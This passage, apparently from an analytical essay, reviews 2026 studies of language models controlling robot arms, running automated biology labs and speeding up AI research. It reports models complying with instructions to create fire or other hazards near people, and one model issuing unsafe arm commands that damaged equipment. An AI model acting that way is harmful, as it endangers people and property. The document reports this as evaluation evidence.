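Astra leads overall because of the open-ended tasks, such as solving an equation or stacking blocks to match a description. Without those tasks, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. So whether the language model outscores the robot policies depends on how much weight a benchmark gives to understanding the instruction.

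The gaps on single tasks are even larger. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no policy managed more than 0.7%. But it never inserted a set of tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time, and it built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy. In one failure it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. In others it missed an object on a moving conveyor belt and fumbled a transfer from one hand to the other. In one attempt at a mahjong task, Astra correctly picked out the tile that matched its opponent's play, but it completed none of its 50 attempts, while the best policy completed 90%.

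Showing Astra how to do a task didn't help either. It succeeded on 22.9% of 340 attempts without a demonstration, 17.9% after seeing one in pictures and 12.9% after reading one as text. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the demonstrations contained no information Astra lacked, or whether Astra copied positions that were right only in the example.

### How much of this is the harness?

Some of Astra's clumsiness came from the software around it. The original harness discarded camera images after two turns and gave the model no new image until each movement had finished. The path planner sometimes swung the arm right across the table, and the model could detect this only afterwards.

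Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, changed these parts one at a time and kept the model the same. They used 111 attempts across all 42 tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. Astra scored 29.7 with the original harness. It scored 38.0 when it could keep every image and each movement stopped after 0.8 seconds so that it could look again. Its score on the precision tasks roughly doubled, from 12.7 to 25.0, about what DM0.5 scores on the full benchmark.

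Next they added readings from the gripper and a rough depth map that another program estimated from the colour images. The map's distances were wrong by tens of centimetres, but the order of objects from near to far was mostly right. With the depth map, Astra closed its gripper on nothing 16 times in 42 attempts, down from 41. Finally, they let the model write short programs to calculate positions from the images, and removed the limit of 100 decisions. These changes brought the score to 50.3, and Astra placed all three tubes in the rack on a layout where it had previously failed.

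In this final form, Astra completed 43.3% of the attempts. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier 22.48%, which covers the full benchmark. It is probably a little high, because the researchers used scores on the same 111 attempts to choose which changes to keep. Still, the score rose by 20 points without any change to the model, so a low score in one harness is a poor guide to what the model can do. Most of the remaining failures were particular to one task, such as a grip that slipped or a plan that didn't suit the arm.

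### Direct control or hybrid control?

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), from a robotics company, compares direct control in simulation with hybrid control, in which Astra reviewed a trained policy's movements. The trained policy was usually $\pi_{0.5}$.

| Test | Direct control | Hybrid control | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten simple tasks with one arm, success | 98% | 92% | 36% |
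| Ten RoboDojo tasks with two arms, success | 26% | 48% | 16% (published results) |
| Fifteen household tasks with a mobile robot, success | 33% | 39% | 23% |
| Ten tasks with jointed hands, score out of 100 | 17 | 62 | 44 |

The simple tasks mostly involved picking up the right object and putting it in the right place. Astra failed only once in 50 attempts, and the policy, which hadn't trained on these tasks, hindered more than it helped. The policy had trained on the RoboDojo benchmark, and on those tasks it supplied 86% of the movements. Astra supplied the rest, for instance to correct the choice of target or line up a grasp.

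In the kitchen tests of July 2026, language models had made a good policy worse by overruling it. The Galbot result is different partly because this policy usually failed, so Astra had little to ruin. If the policy would have succeeded 15.7% of the time on its own, then even if Astra never spoiled a good attempt, it must have rescued at least 38% of the bad ones to reach 48%:

$$\frac{0.48 - 0.157}{1 - 0.157} \approx 0.38$$

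The 15.7% comes from published results, not from runs on the same starting positions, so the estimate is rough. On the household tasks, where the researchers used the same starting positions, adding Astra also turned some successes into failures. The policy alone set up a mug at a coffee machine in three of five attempts, but both arrangements with Astra failed every time.

A trained policy seems to help most when its training included something close to the task. On the household tasks that combined steps in ways new to the policy, direct control succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts, hybrid control in nine and the policy in one.

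Jointed hands were much harder for Astra to control directly. In one test, it started with an object in the hand and had to keep turning it. A policy trained for the job kept a cylinder at the right angle 77% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Astra. When the object was a box, Astra never dropped it but turned it too slowly. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go while the others hold on, but Astra mostly kept holding on with all of them.

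Astra was far better at finding its way around, which earlier models had struggled with. With one forward-facing camera and no map, it followed spoken-style directions through simulated buildings in 46 of 50 attempts on one set of routes and 39 of 50 on another. It also beat every specialised navigation system that the Galbot Team ran on the same routes. When it had to search for an object, it succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts in one set of buildings and 28 of 50 in another, often after long detours. Its commands in these tests were simple steps and turns, so the results measure navigation, not control of legs or wheels.

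### Have other models caught up?

Astra was the only strong language model in the first RoboDojo test, but models from other companies soon reached a similar level. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, ran four models on another simulated benchmark, RoboColiseum, in October 2026. All four used the same harness, which included a noisy depth sensor. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit:

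| System | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| The four leading robot policies | 0.82–0.90 | 0.47–0.74 | 0.63–0.66 |

Claude Opus 5.5 did marginally better than Astra at manipulation, but the researchers ran each case only once. Gemini 4 Argon used a lower reasoning setting than the others because its responses were too slow. All four models follow instructions about as well as the robot policies or better, but they are clearly worse at handling objects, which is the same pattern Astra showed on RoboDojo.

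The instruction tests mostly ask the robot to pick up a particular object, while the manipulation tests include pouring, scooping and sorting. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they ran out of steps while still trying to grip the rim. In a case study with Astra, the model correctly had the robot hold a pot, but the grip was poor until the researchers explained how to hold it by the handles with both hands.

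A larger comparison, *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), let eight models choose whether to control a robot directly, write a program to control it or train a policy. On 456 hard simulated tasks, Astra succeeded in 34%, Opus 5.5 in 25%, Argon in 24% and the next best model, Kimi 3.1 Pro, in 10%. Opus 5.5 and Argon both came out after Astra, and in these comparisons they are also among the best models but do not clearly outperform it.

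In the same study, the researchers also let the models read the exact state of the simulator and start again as often as they liked on 391 of the tasks. Astra's success rate rose from 30% to 77%, so the simulated robots were physically capable of most of the tasks. With unlimited tries, Astra could usually find a sequence of movements that worked, but it usually couldn't produce one on the first try from the sensor data. Repeated tries helped it more than exact information did, but a robot in a real kitchen can't reset the scene after it breaks a glass.

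### On physical arms

Zhang and colleagues also planned a full test of Astra on physical robots, but they stopped it after the model repeatedly gave unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Of the 33 attempts they kept, one was a complete success. They hadn't selected these attempts to be representative, so they don't report a success rate. The damage alone shows that the set-up wasn't safe to run unattended.

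Others had better results with easier tasks. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that Astra could reliably use a physical robot to pick things up and put them down. Its success rate across all the physical tasks was 40%, and it always failed some of the tasks that required precise alignment. Astra completed 11% of a set of simulated tasks that required little understanding but a lot of careful turning and aligning.

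In the physical trials by Huang and colleagues, Astra picked up cups and stacked blocks using cameras alone. It kept missing its grasp when it tried to fold a towel, but succeeded after the robot got a depth sensor. It could fold a garment in half but not complete a longer folding sequence.

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Robots*, compared several models on the same physical two-armed robot, with 20 attempts at each of four tasks: stacking bowls, storing an object in a safe, sorting objects and capping a pen. Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. Four tasks are a narrow test, but the newer models did clearly better on a real robot, and simulated scores don't always carry over to real robots.

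Leet and colleagues protected their robot with software that kept every command within the arm's limits. This can prevent some kinds of damage, but the robot can still make a bad movement within those limits.

### Do models refuse unsafe physical instructions?

The same researchers also gave six language models four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. One instruction asked the robot to damage a human-shaped object, and four of the six models refused it in most attempts. The other three instructions would have created a hazard, such as a fire, for anyone nearby. No model refused any of these three more than once in 20 attempts.

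A plausible explanation for the difference is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly in conversation, where the danger is usually in the words. A request to put one household object next to another contains no alarming words, so the model has to identify the objects from the camera image and predict what will happen to them. Four instructions are too few to test this explanation. The refusal rates also don't show how often a robot completed the dangerous task, since a model can agree to it and then drop the object.

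Robots' clumsiness therefore provides some protection for now, but not reliably. A robot that can pick up an object and put it in the right place 98% of the time in simulation has most of the skill needed to cause many household accidents.

### Did the tests favour the language models?

The RoboDojo comparison wasn't entirely even. Astra received a written description of each task and of the stages that earn credit, which Zhang and colleagues took from the benchmark's documentation. They used the policies' published results and didn't rerun the policies with the same text. But at least some of the policies had trained on RoboDojo's own tasks. The hints can't explain the gap between Astra and GPT-5.5, because both models received them. Huang and colleagues gave no such hints, and their four models still followed instructions very well. I suspect hints help more with knowing how to hold things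 than with understanding a task.

Astra's training data is a bigger unknown. The model is closed, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI trained it on robot recordings, simulators like these or the benchmark itself. If so, its ability to move an arm may come from the kind of practice that robot policies get rather than from general intelligence. The gains on physical robots make it less likely that Astra simply memorised a benchmark, but it could still have had a lot of practice on other robots.

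The simulator also usually pauses while the model chooses its next action. *Embodied First Exam* measured the effect of this pause on 54 tasks in which things move. Astra solved 23 tasks when the simulation paused for each decision and 17 when it kept running. Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4, and Argon from 15 to 5. The loss would probably be greater if the models had to choose every movement as it happened, because some of these simulations ran slower than real time and the models often wrote a program in advance.

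### Half an hour to pick up a block

An arm fixed to a table can stay still until its next command, but these pauses make tasks slow. Huang and colleagues timed Astra on ten simulated tasks, nine of which only involved picking up the right object. It averaged 32.5 minutes and about 17 decisions per task. When Astra set the joint angles itself, the average time fell to just under 20 minutes, but it completed eight of the ten tasks instead of nine.

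Walking shows the problem at its worst. The Galbot Team asked Astra to plan a humanoid's whole-body motion around obstacles, and a trained controller then tried to follow the plan. Each plan covered half a second and needed 1,625 numbers that were consistent with one another. Astra took 39.86 seconds per call on average. Its last attempt covered 30 seconds of movement in 250 calls:

$$250 \times 39.86 \approx 9{,}965\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.8\ \text{hours}$$

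The simulator was paused for all of that time, but the robot still stopped 6.5 metres short of its goal. A specialised motion planner took about 0.08 seconds per call and got the robot there in 13 seconds. The 40-second figure applies only to this walking test.

Direct control is also expensive, because the model processes the history of the attempt again before each decision. In the Galbot tests on RoboDojo, 50 attempts under direct control used 1.13 billion tokens, or about 23 million each. Nearly all of these tokens were repeated input, which providers charge less for. Hybrid control used 45% fewer tokens on the same tasks. But on the household tasks it needed more calls than direct control, because Astra had to review the policy's proposals even when it accepted them.

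Wang, Dang and colleagues put the cost of the best version of their harness at $12.53 or more per attempt. RoboDojo allows at most 500 control steps per attempt, which is 20 seconds of movement at 25 steps a second. At that rate, an hour of movement costs over $2,000, about a hundred times the wage of a teleoperator on $20 an hour. The early harness with full history and short movements cost $4.94 per attempt, so much of the improvement in the score came from using more tokens.

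At these prices, direct control makes sense for research, or for a rare job where nobody has trained a policy and delays are acceptable. Engineers could also record successful attempts and use them to train a faster policy.

### What does a 25-fold jump show?

Astra's success rate on RoboDojo was about 25 times GPT-5.5's. Ratios like this are easy to get when the smaller number is close to zero, and a moderate improvement at each step of a task can be enough to produce one. Suppose a task has ten steps that fail independently. A model that gets each step right 62% of the time will complete the task in 0.8% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 86% of the time will complete it in 22%.

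That can't be the whole explanation, though. If GPT-5.5 had been getting 62% of the steps right, it would often have completed part of the task and earned partial credit. But its score with partial credit was only 1.13 out of 100, against 28.97 for Astra, which is also a 25-fold difference. GPT-5.5 apparently failed near the start of most attempts. In *Embodied First Exam*, too, the weaker models were much more likely to fail before the robot had touched the right object.

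So the jump may mostly reflect one basic skill, getting the gripper to the object, which nearly every task needs and which GPT-5.5 lacked. Forecasters can infer little from a score near zero about how far away success is, because a single missing skill can hold down the score on dozens of tasks. A forecast based on GPT-5.5's 0.88% that language models would need many years to control an arm would have been wrong within months.

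The other lesson is that the same jump can't happen again, because Astra can already reach for objects. It now fails at things like aligning them, keeping its grip, handling moving targets and controlling fingers. These may be separate skills, and some depend on forces that cameras don't show. But Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could use touch-sensor readings to correct its movements, so such sensors may be able to supply the missing information.

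For the connection claim, the results depend on the task. Getting a general-purpose model to pick up an object with a simple gripper is no longer a hard technical problem, at least in simulation and with plenty of time, but getting it to control a jointed hand or a walking body still is. The most useful evidence on whether that will change quickly would come from testing each new model on the same precision tasks, both in simulation and on a physical arm, with the same harness, hints and budget.

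## What happens when AI models direct laboratory work?

Language models still struggle to put a tube into a rack with a robot arm. In some laboratories, machines already move the samples and measure out the liquids, so the model only has to decide what goes into each experiment.

Biologists run many of their experiments in microplates, which are plastic trays with 96 or 384 small wells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a Boston laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Its instruments sit on carts, and each cart holds one type, such as an incubator or a liquid handler, which dispenses exact volumes. A six-jointed arm moves plates between the instrument and a track that leads to the other carts. The plates have a standard outline, so the arm never has to adapt its grip to a new object. Software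 runs the whole sequence from a written workflow.

A kitchen robot must handle wet mugs and objects that nobody has measured. At Ginkgo, a model can order half a microlitre of glucose solution for a particular well without specifying how to move the liquid. But this only works for experiments that the machines can carry out. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Yuval Elani of Imperial College London, who works on biochemical technologies. He says biology will need robots for the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost by instinct, and that such robots aren't close.

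### The closed loop

A self-driving laboratory is one in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out, in a loop:

1. *Propose.* The software picks a batch of experiments, such as 78 recipes for a chemical mixture.
2. *Run.* The machines mix the ingredients and keep them at the right temperature.
3. *Measure.* An instrument records a result for each recipe, such as how brightly it glows.
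4. *Update.* The software revises its view of what works and proposes the next batch.

The idea of AI directing laboratory work is older than language models. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) identifies Adam, a robot that studied yeast in the 2000s, as the first published system to design and run experiments in a closed loop.

Many later laboratories used a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation for steps 1 and 4. For each untested recipe, the program predicts a result $\mu$ and estimates the prediction's uncertainty $\sigma$. One common rule is to test the recipe with the highest $\mu + \kappa\sigma$, where $\kappa$ sets the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose recipe A has a predicted yield of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while recipe B has a predicted yield of 1.8 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With $\kappa = 1$, A scores 2.1 and B scores 2.3, so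 the program tests B, which will probably yield less than A but could yield much more.

Such a program can only search the list of options it is given. A language model can also suggest an ingredient that isn't on the list, because its training data includes text about similar experiments.

### Coscientist and the A-Lab

Two systems from 2023 made self-driving laboratories widely known. Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, used agents based on GPT-4 to direct chemical experiments, according to *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026). It took a goal in plain English, looked up the chemistry online and wrote code for a liquid-handling robot. In its best-known test, it planned two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. Its first program used the wrong name for a heater command, so it checked the robot's documentation and corrected the code. The reactions produced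 the intended chemicals, although people still carried the plates between machines.

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used robots to make inorganic powders. The robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then took an X-ray pattern of each product so that software could identify it. The A-Lab's researchers reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. In 2024, a group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalyzed the X-ray patterns and concluded that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials. They argued that the automated analysis was poor, and that many of the products were known compounds in which different metal atoms share the same positions at random, which the software had misidentified as new compounds with an orderly arrangement.

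The critics disputed step 3, the measurement, but not the robots' ability to mix and heat powders. A measurement mistake is especially harmful in a closed loop, because the software learns from the wrong result and plans the next batch around it.

### GPT-5 and a cheaper protein

The largest recent test used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to run experiments at Ginkgo aimed at lowering the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, biologists make a protein with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture contains the bacterial extract, DNA that encodes the protein, and many salts, building blocks and energy sources. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from its brightness.

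GPT-5 designed each plate as a file listing 78 recipes, with four copies of each. A validation program rejected any design that the machines couldn't run, so the researchers asked for twice as many designs as they needed. The laboratory ran 480 plates in six rounds over six months. Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 recipes, but their counts for the six rounds add up to 28,008.

The researchers later found basic design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 had converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, and every well contained only glucose and ribose.

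The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for a recipe that another group had published in August 2025. That is a 40% reduction, and the yield rose by 27%. But people did a good deal of the work:

| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the recipes and interpreting the results | GPT-5 |
| Writing the machines' workflows | Ginkgo staff |
| Dispensing, incubating and measuring on plates | Automated instruments |
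| Preparing and loading the ingredients | People |
| Fixing ingredients that clogged or dispensed unevenly | People, partly in response to GPT-5's notes |
| Buying the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested | People |
| Testing the best recipes in 2-millilitre tubes | People |

The $422 figure comes from the tubes listed in the last row. In a 384-well plate, the same recipe made less than a tenth as much protein, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture.

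It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. A litre of the mixture costs the price per gram multiplied by the yield in grams, so it fell from $1,676 to

$$422 \times 3.04 \approx \$1{,}283.$$

The ingredients that GPT-5 varied account for only about $64 of the $393 saved per litre. The rest came from using less bacterial extract and less DNA, and Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed the amount of each for every reaction. So people, not the model, seem to have made that saving. GPT-5's recipes still had to produce more protein from less extract, and they did. But the biggest improvement came in the fourth round, just after the researchers introduced a better extract and a new DNA design, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the rival group's paper. They made these changes together, so nobody can separate the effects.

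The $698 figure also comes from the other group's own laboratory, not from a side-by-side test. A stronger test would have given the same 480 plates to GPT-5, a Bayesian program and a team of biologists. The new recipes may need more work for other proteins. When the researchers tried one recipe on twelve other proteins, only six showed up clearly in a standard test.

The result is still informative about the connection claim. A general-purpose model ran hundreds of plates with very few serious errors because engineers had spent years turning laboratory work into commands that software can check.

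### Protocols and better guesses

Smith and colleagues deliberately didn't let GPT-5 write the machines' workflows, but ProtoPilot, the system described in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), does write them. Its language-model agents draft a protocol, turn it into robot code, run it and revise it based on the results. First drafts rarely succeed because samples get lost and reactions work poorly. ProtoPilot's developers still want to test it on more kinds of experiments, more instruments and harder failures.

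*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes AI agents revising a method that uses an enzyme to build DNA one base at a time. When the yield was too low, the agents added a detergent and raised the concentration of the enzyme and other ingredients. The average yield per step reached 97.7% on a sequence of eight bases. At that yield, about 83% of eight-base strands would be correct ($0.977^8 \approx 0.83$), but only about 10% of strands with 100 bases would be complete. The method would need much more improvement before anyone used it to build a gene.

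Models can also reduce the number of experiments by making better guesses. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which Claude designed proteins that stick to a chosen target. On a target called RBX1, 40% of the designs worked, compared with 3.7% of human entries in an earlier contest, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. At those rates, a laboratory would have to test an average of 2.5 designs instead of 27 to find one that works. These are the company's figures, and contest entrants aren't necessarily experts, so the advantage over a good protein designer could be much smaller. But a model that guesses well needs less physical work, which counts against the strictest version of the pace claim.

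### The enzyme that Claude found

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. They first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA, and Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could spot patterns like that by itself.

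Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for it and chose 20 for a closer look. One of these, from viruses that infect bacteria, sat beside a gene for an unknown protein and a row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

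The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claims only the repeats and the partner protein as new. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists hadn't reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. He said his material might have entered the model's training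 data, but he thought a likelier explanation was that people had given the search more knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic's best evidence is the transcripts of the search. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. This is good evidence that Claude noticed the pattern during the search, but it can't rule out that training on related work had made the model more likely to look there. Searching the training data for Mestre's drafts would help to settle the first explanation. The second is partly a matter of degree, since the biologists chose the enzyme family and the database, and several of them are experts in the field.

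Either way, Claude's part was a computer search. It will take slow bench experiments to find out what the system does and whether it can edit genes. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said that month that using AI to automate such work was in its "very early innings", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme*.

### When the hands belong to a beginner

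In a laboratory without robots, a model can advise a person instead. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this helps people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. For each task, they received a goal but no protocol and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

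The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with a language model completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no language model (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't detect even a fairly large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the language-model group's success rate runs from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

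The researchers later combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a language model raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a language model might make no difference or even lower the success rate. The gain was clearest in growing cells, where 69% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That group also got further through the tasks. Of the 22 steps tracked, 21 were completed by more people in the language-model group than in the other group.

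Participants' poor manual skill was one problem, but the models also lacked knowledge. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show how to hold a pipette. The companies' safety filters were off, so filtering didn't cause the low success rates.

This is fairly strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 couldn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about a skilled technician following a model's instructions. The participants also decided when to ask for help, so no model directed the work.

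### Waiting for the result

Even a perfect pair of hands has to wait for cells to grow. Suppose an assay, meaning a test that measures the result of an experiment, takes three days. Each experiment depends on the previous result, and the planner takes $t$ days to design the next one. The laboratory can then complete

$$\frac{365}{3 + t}\ \text{rounds a year.}$$

If people take four days to analyse the data and plan, they complete 52 rounds. A model that does this in an hour completes 120, more than twice as many. A model that does it in one second completes about 122, only about two more than the model that takes an hour.

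AI models could plausibly speed up the interpretation of laboratory results. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), immunologists gave GPT-5 Pro their data on immune cells and judged that it could have explained a puzzling result within minutes. It also proposed several further experiments, which the immunologists still had to do before they could publish.

Laboratories can test more ideas in each round by running experiments in parallel. A plate with 78 recipes tests 78 ideas in the same three days, and ten plates test 780. This works well when the ideas don't depend on one another, as in a search for the best of many known options. Parallel testing also means that a better hit rate may not save time. If a laboratory can fit 27 protein designs on one plate, testing 27 to find a good one takes about as long as testing 2.5, although it costs more.

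Parallel runs are less useful when each choice depends on the last result. Suppose a project involves ten choices in a row, with four options each. Making them one at a time takes ten three-day rounds, or 30 days. The laboratory could instead test every combination of the first three choices at once. This takes $4^3 = 64$ wells, which fit on one plate, and finishes three rounds' work in three days. But each further choice multiplies the number of wells by four, so testing all ten at once would take $4^{10}$, or over a million. Some steps can't overlap at all, because the laboratory needs the product of one before it can start the next.

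A better model can help here by ruling out options in advance. If it could reliably discard two of the four options for each of the ten choices, testing every remaining combination would take only 1,024 wells.

The GPT-5 study completed six rounds in six months, and waiting for reactions wasn't what held it up. The standard incubation took 20 hours, so the six rounds would have needed five days of incubation in total if each round's plates had incubated together. Smith and colleagues don't break down the rest of the time, but during those months people reformulated ingredients, bought new ones, and changed the DNA and the extract. Other users of the laboratory also caused delays, and some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the machines were busy.

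OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science and says autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. The study is better evidence that these laboratories can run very large batches than that they can iterate quickly. The last three rounds took only two months, though, so the team was getting faster. The 20-hour incubation wasn't entirely fixed either, because Ginkgo incubated some plates for six hours with shaking instead.

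## Does AI research itself depend on physical manipulation?

AI researchers mostly wait for computers, whereas biologists often have to wait for cells to grow. In a typical AI experiment, a researcher types a command to train two small models that differ in one setting, then compares their scores. None of this requires handling physical materials. So if physical work limits AI progress, it most likely does so through the supply of computers.

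### What goes into a better model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has listed over sixty tasks that make up AI research at a leading company. The inputs to this work differ in how much handling they involve:

| Input | What it is | Who or what handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Deciding what to try | Nobody, because it is wholly digital |
| Code | Programs that train and test models | Nobody, because it is wholly digital |
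| Experiments | Trial runs on computers that already exist | Nobody, apart from repairs to the computers |
| Data | Text, images, and problems with checkable answers | Mostly nobody, but recordings of physical work need a person or a robot |
| Computing power | Time on installed chips | Technicians replace broken parts, and researchers touch nothing |
| Electricity | Power for the chips | Crews build and repair the supply, and researchers touch nothing |
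| New chips | Processors and memory | Mostly factory machines, which people install and repair |
| Buildings | Data centres, chip factories and power stations | Construction workers and electricians |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and the final training of models used the other 10%.

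Many other sciences require far more physical manipulation than AI research does. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reviews 14 tasks that medical scientists do and classifies only six as requiring abstract reasoning alone. The most important task on the list is following safety procedures with toxic materials. This is a good reason to doubt that a model that can't manipulate objects could take over medical research, but it is only weak evidence about AI research, where the experiments are programs.

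### The software feedback loop

AI might therefore be able to improve AI using only the computers that already exist. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this could greatly accelerate progress. The loop has three steps:

1. Researchers find a better algorithm, so the same computing power produces a more capable model.
2. The more capable model does some of the research, and does it better or faster than the last one.
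3. The extra research finds the next better algorithm.

The first step has happened many times. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

But a loop can exist without speeding up, because good ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company takes a year to double the efficiency of its algorithms, and each further doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. If each better model makes research three times as productive, the next doubling takes eight months and the one after that takes about five. If each makes research only 1.5 times as productive, those doublings take 16 and 21 months. Cunningham and colleagues call the first case "self-sustaining acceleration". In the second case AI still helps, but progress slows unless the company keeps adding people or computers.

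Researchers at Forethought, the organisation that published Eth and Davidson's report, distinguish this software loop from two others. In one, AI also designs better chips, which factories must then make. In the other, AI also expands the industry that produces the chips, including the factories. Only the software loop can run without anybody making or moving anything, so it poses the greatest challenge to the pace claim.

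### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 of them. Even if AI cut those 90 days to zero, the project would still take ten, so it would go at most ten times as fast.

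| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part is 100 times as fast | That part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI would make only a small difference overall. That is right if those parts are half the work, because a research team would then go only about twice as fast. If they are 90% of the work, the team would go about nine times as fast, which would be a very big change.

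As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, reviewing that code became the bottleneck, which Anthropic calls a textbook example of this law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Code review happens entirely on a screen, so a robot wouldn't help with it.

Amdahl's law fits the manual jobs in the table of inputs less well, because manual work limits the pace of research only when researchers have to wait for it. A technician who spends an hour replacing a failed server doesn't usually delay a research project by an hour, since the other servers keep running.

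### Can more thinking replace computing power?

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed list of tasks. A research team with unlimited labour but the same number of computers could change how it works, for instance by planning each experiment more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early, or learning more from small models. The main disagreement about the software loop is over how much such changes can help.

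Economists often describe such trade-offs with the following formula, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is computing power and $L$ is research labour, including the labour of AI. All three equal 1 today. The number $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is negative and computing power stays at 1, then $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$. For $\rho = -0.4$, the limit is $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7 times today's pace.

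| $\rho$ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No limit |

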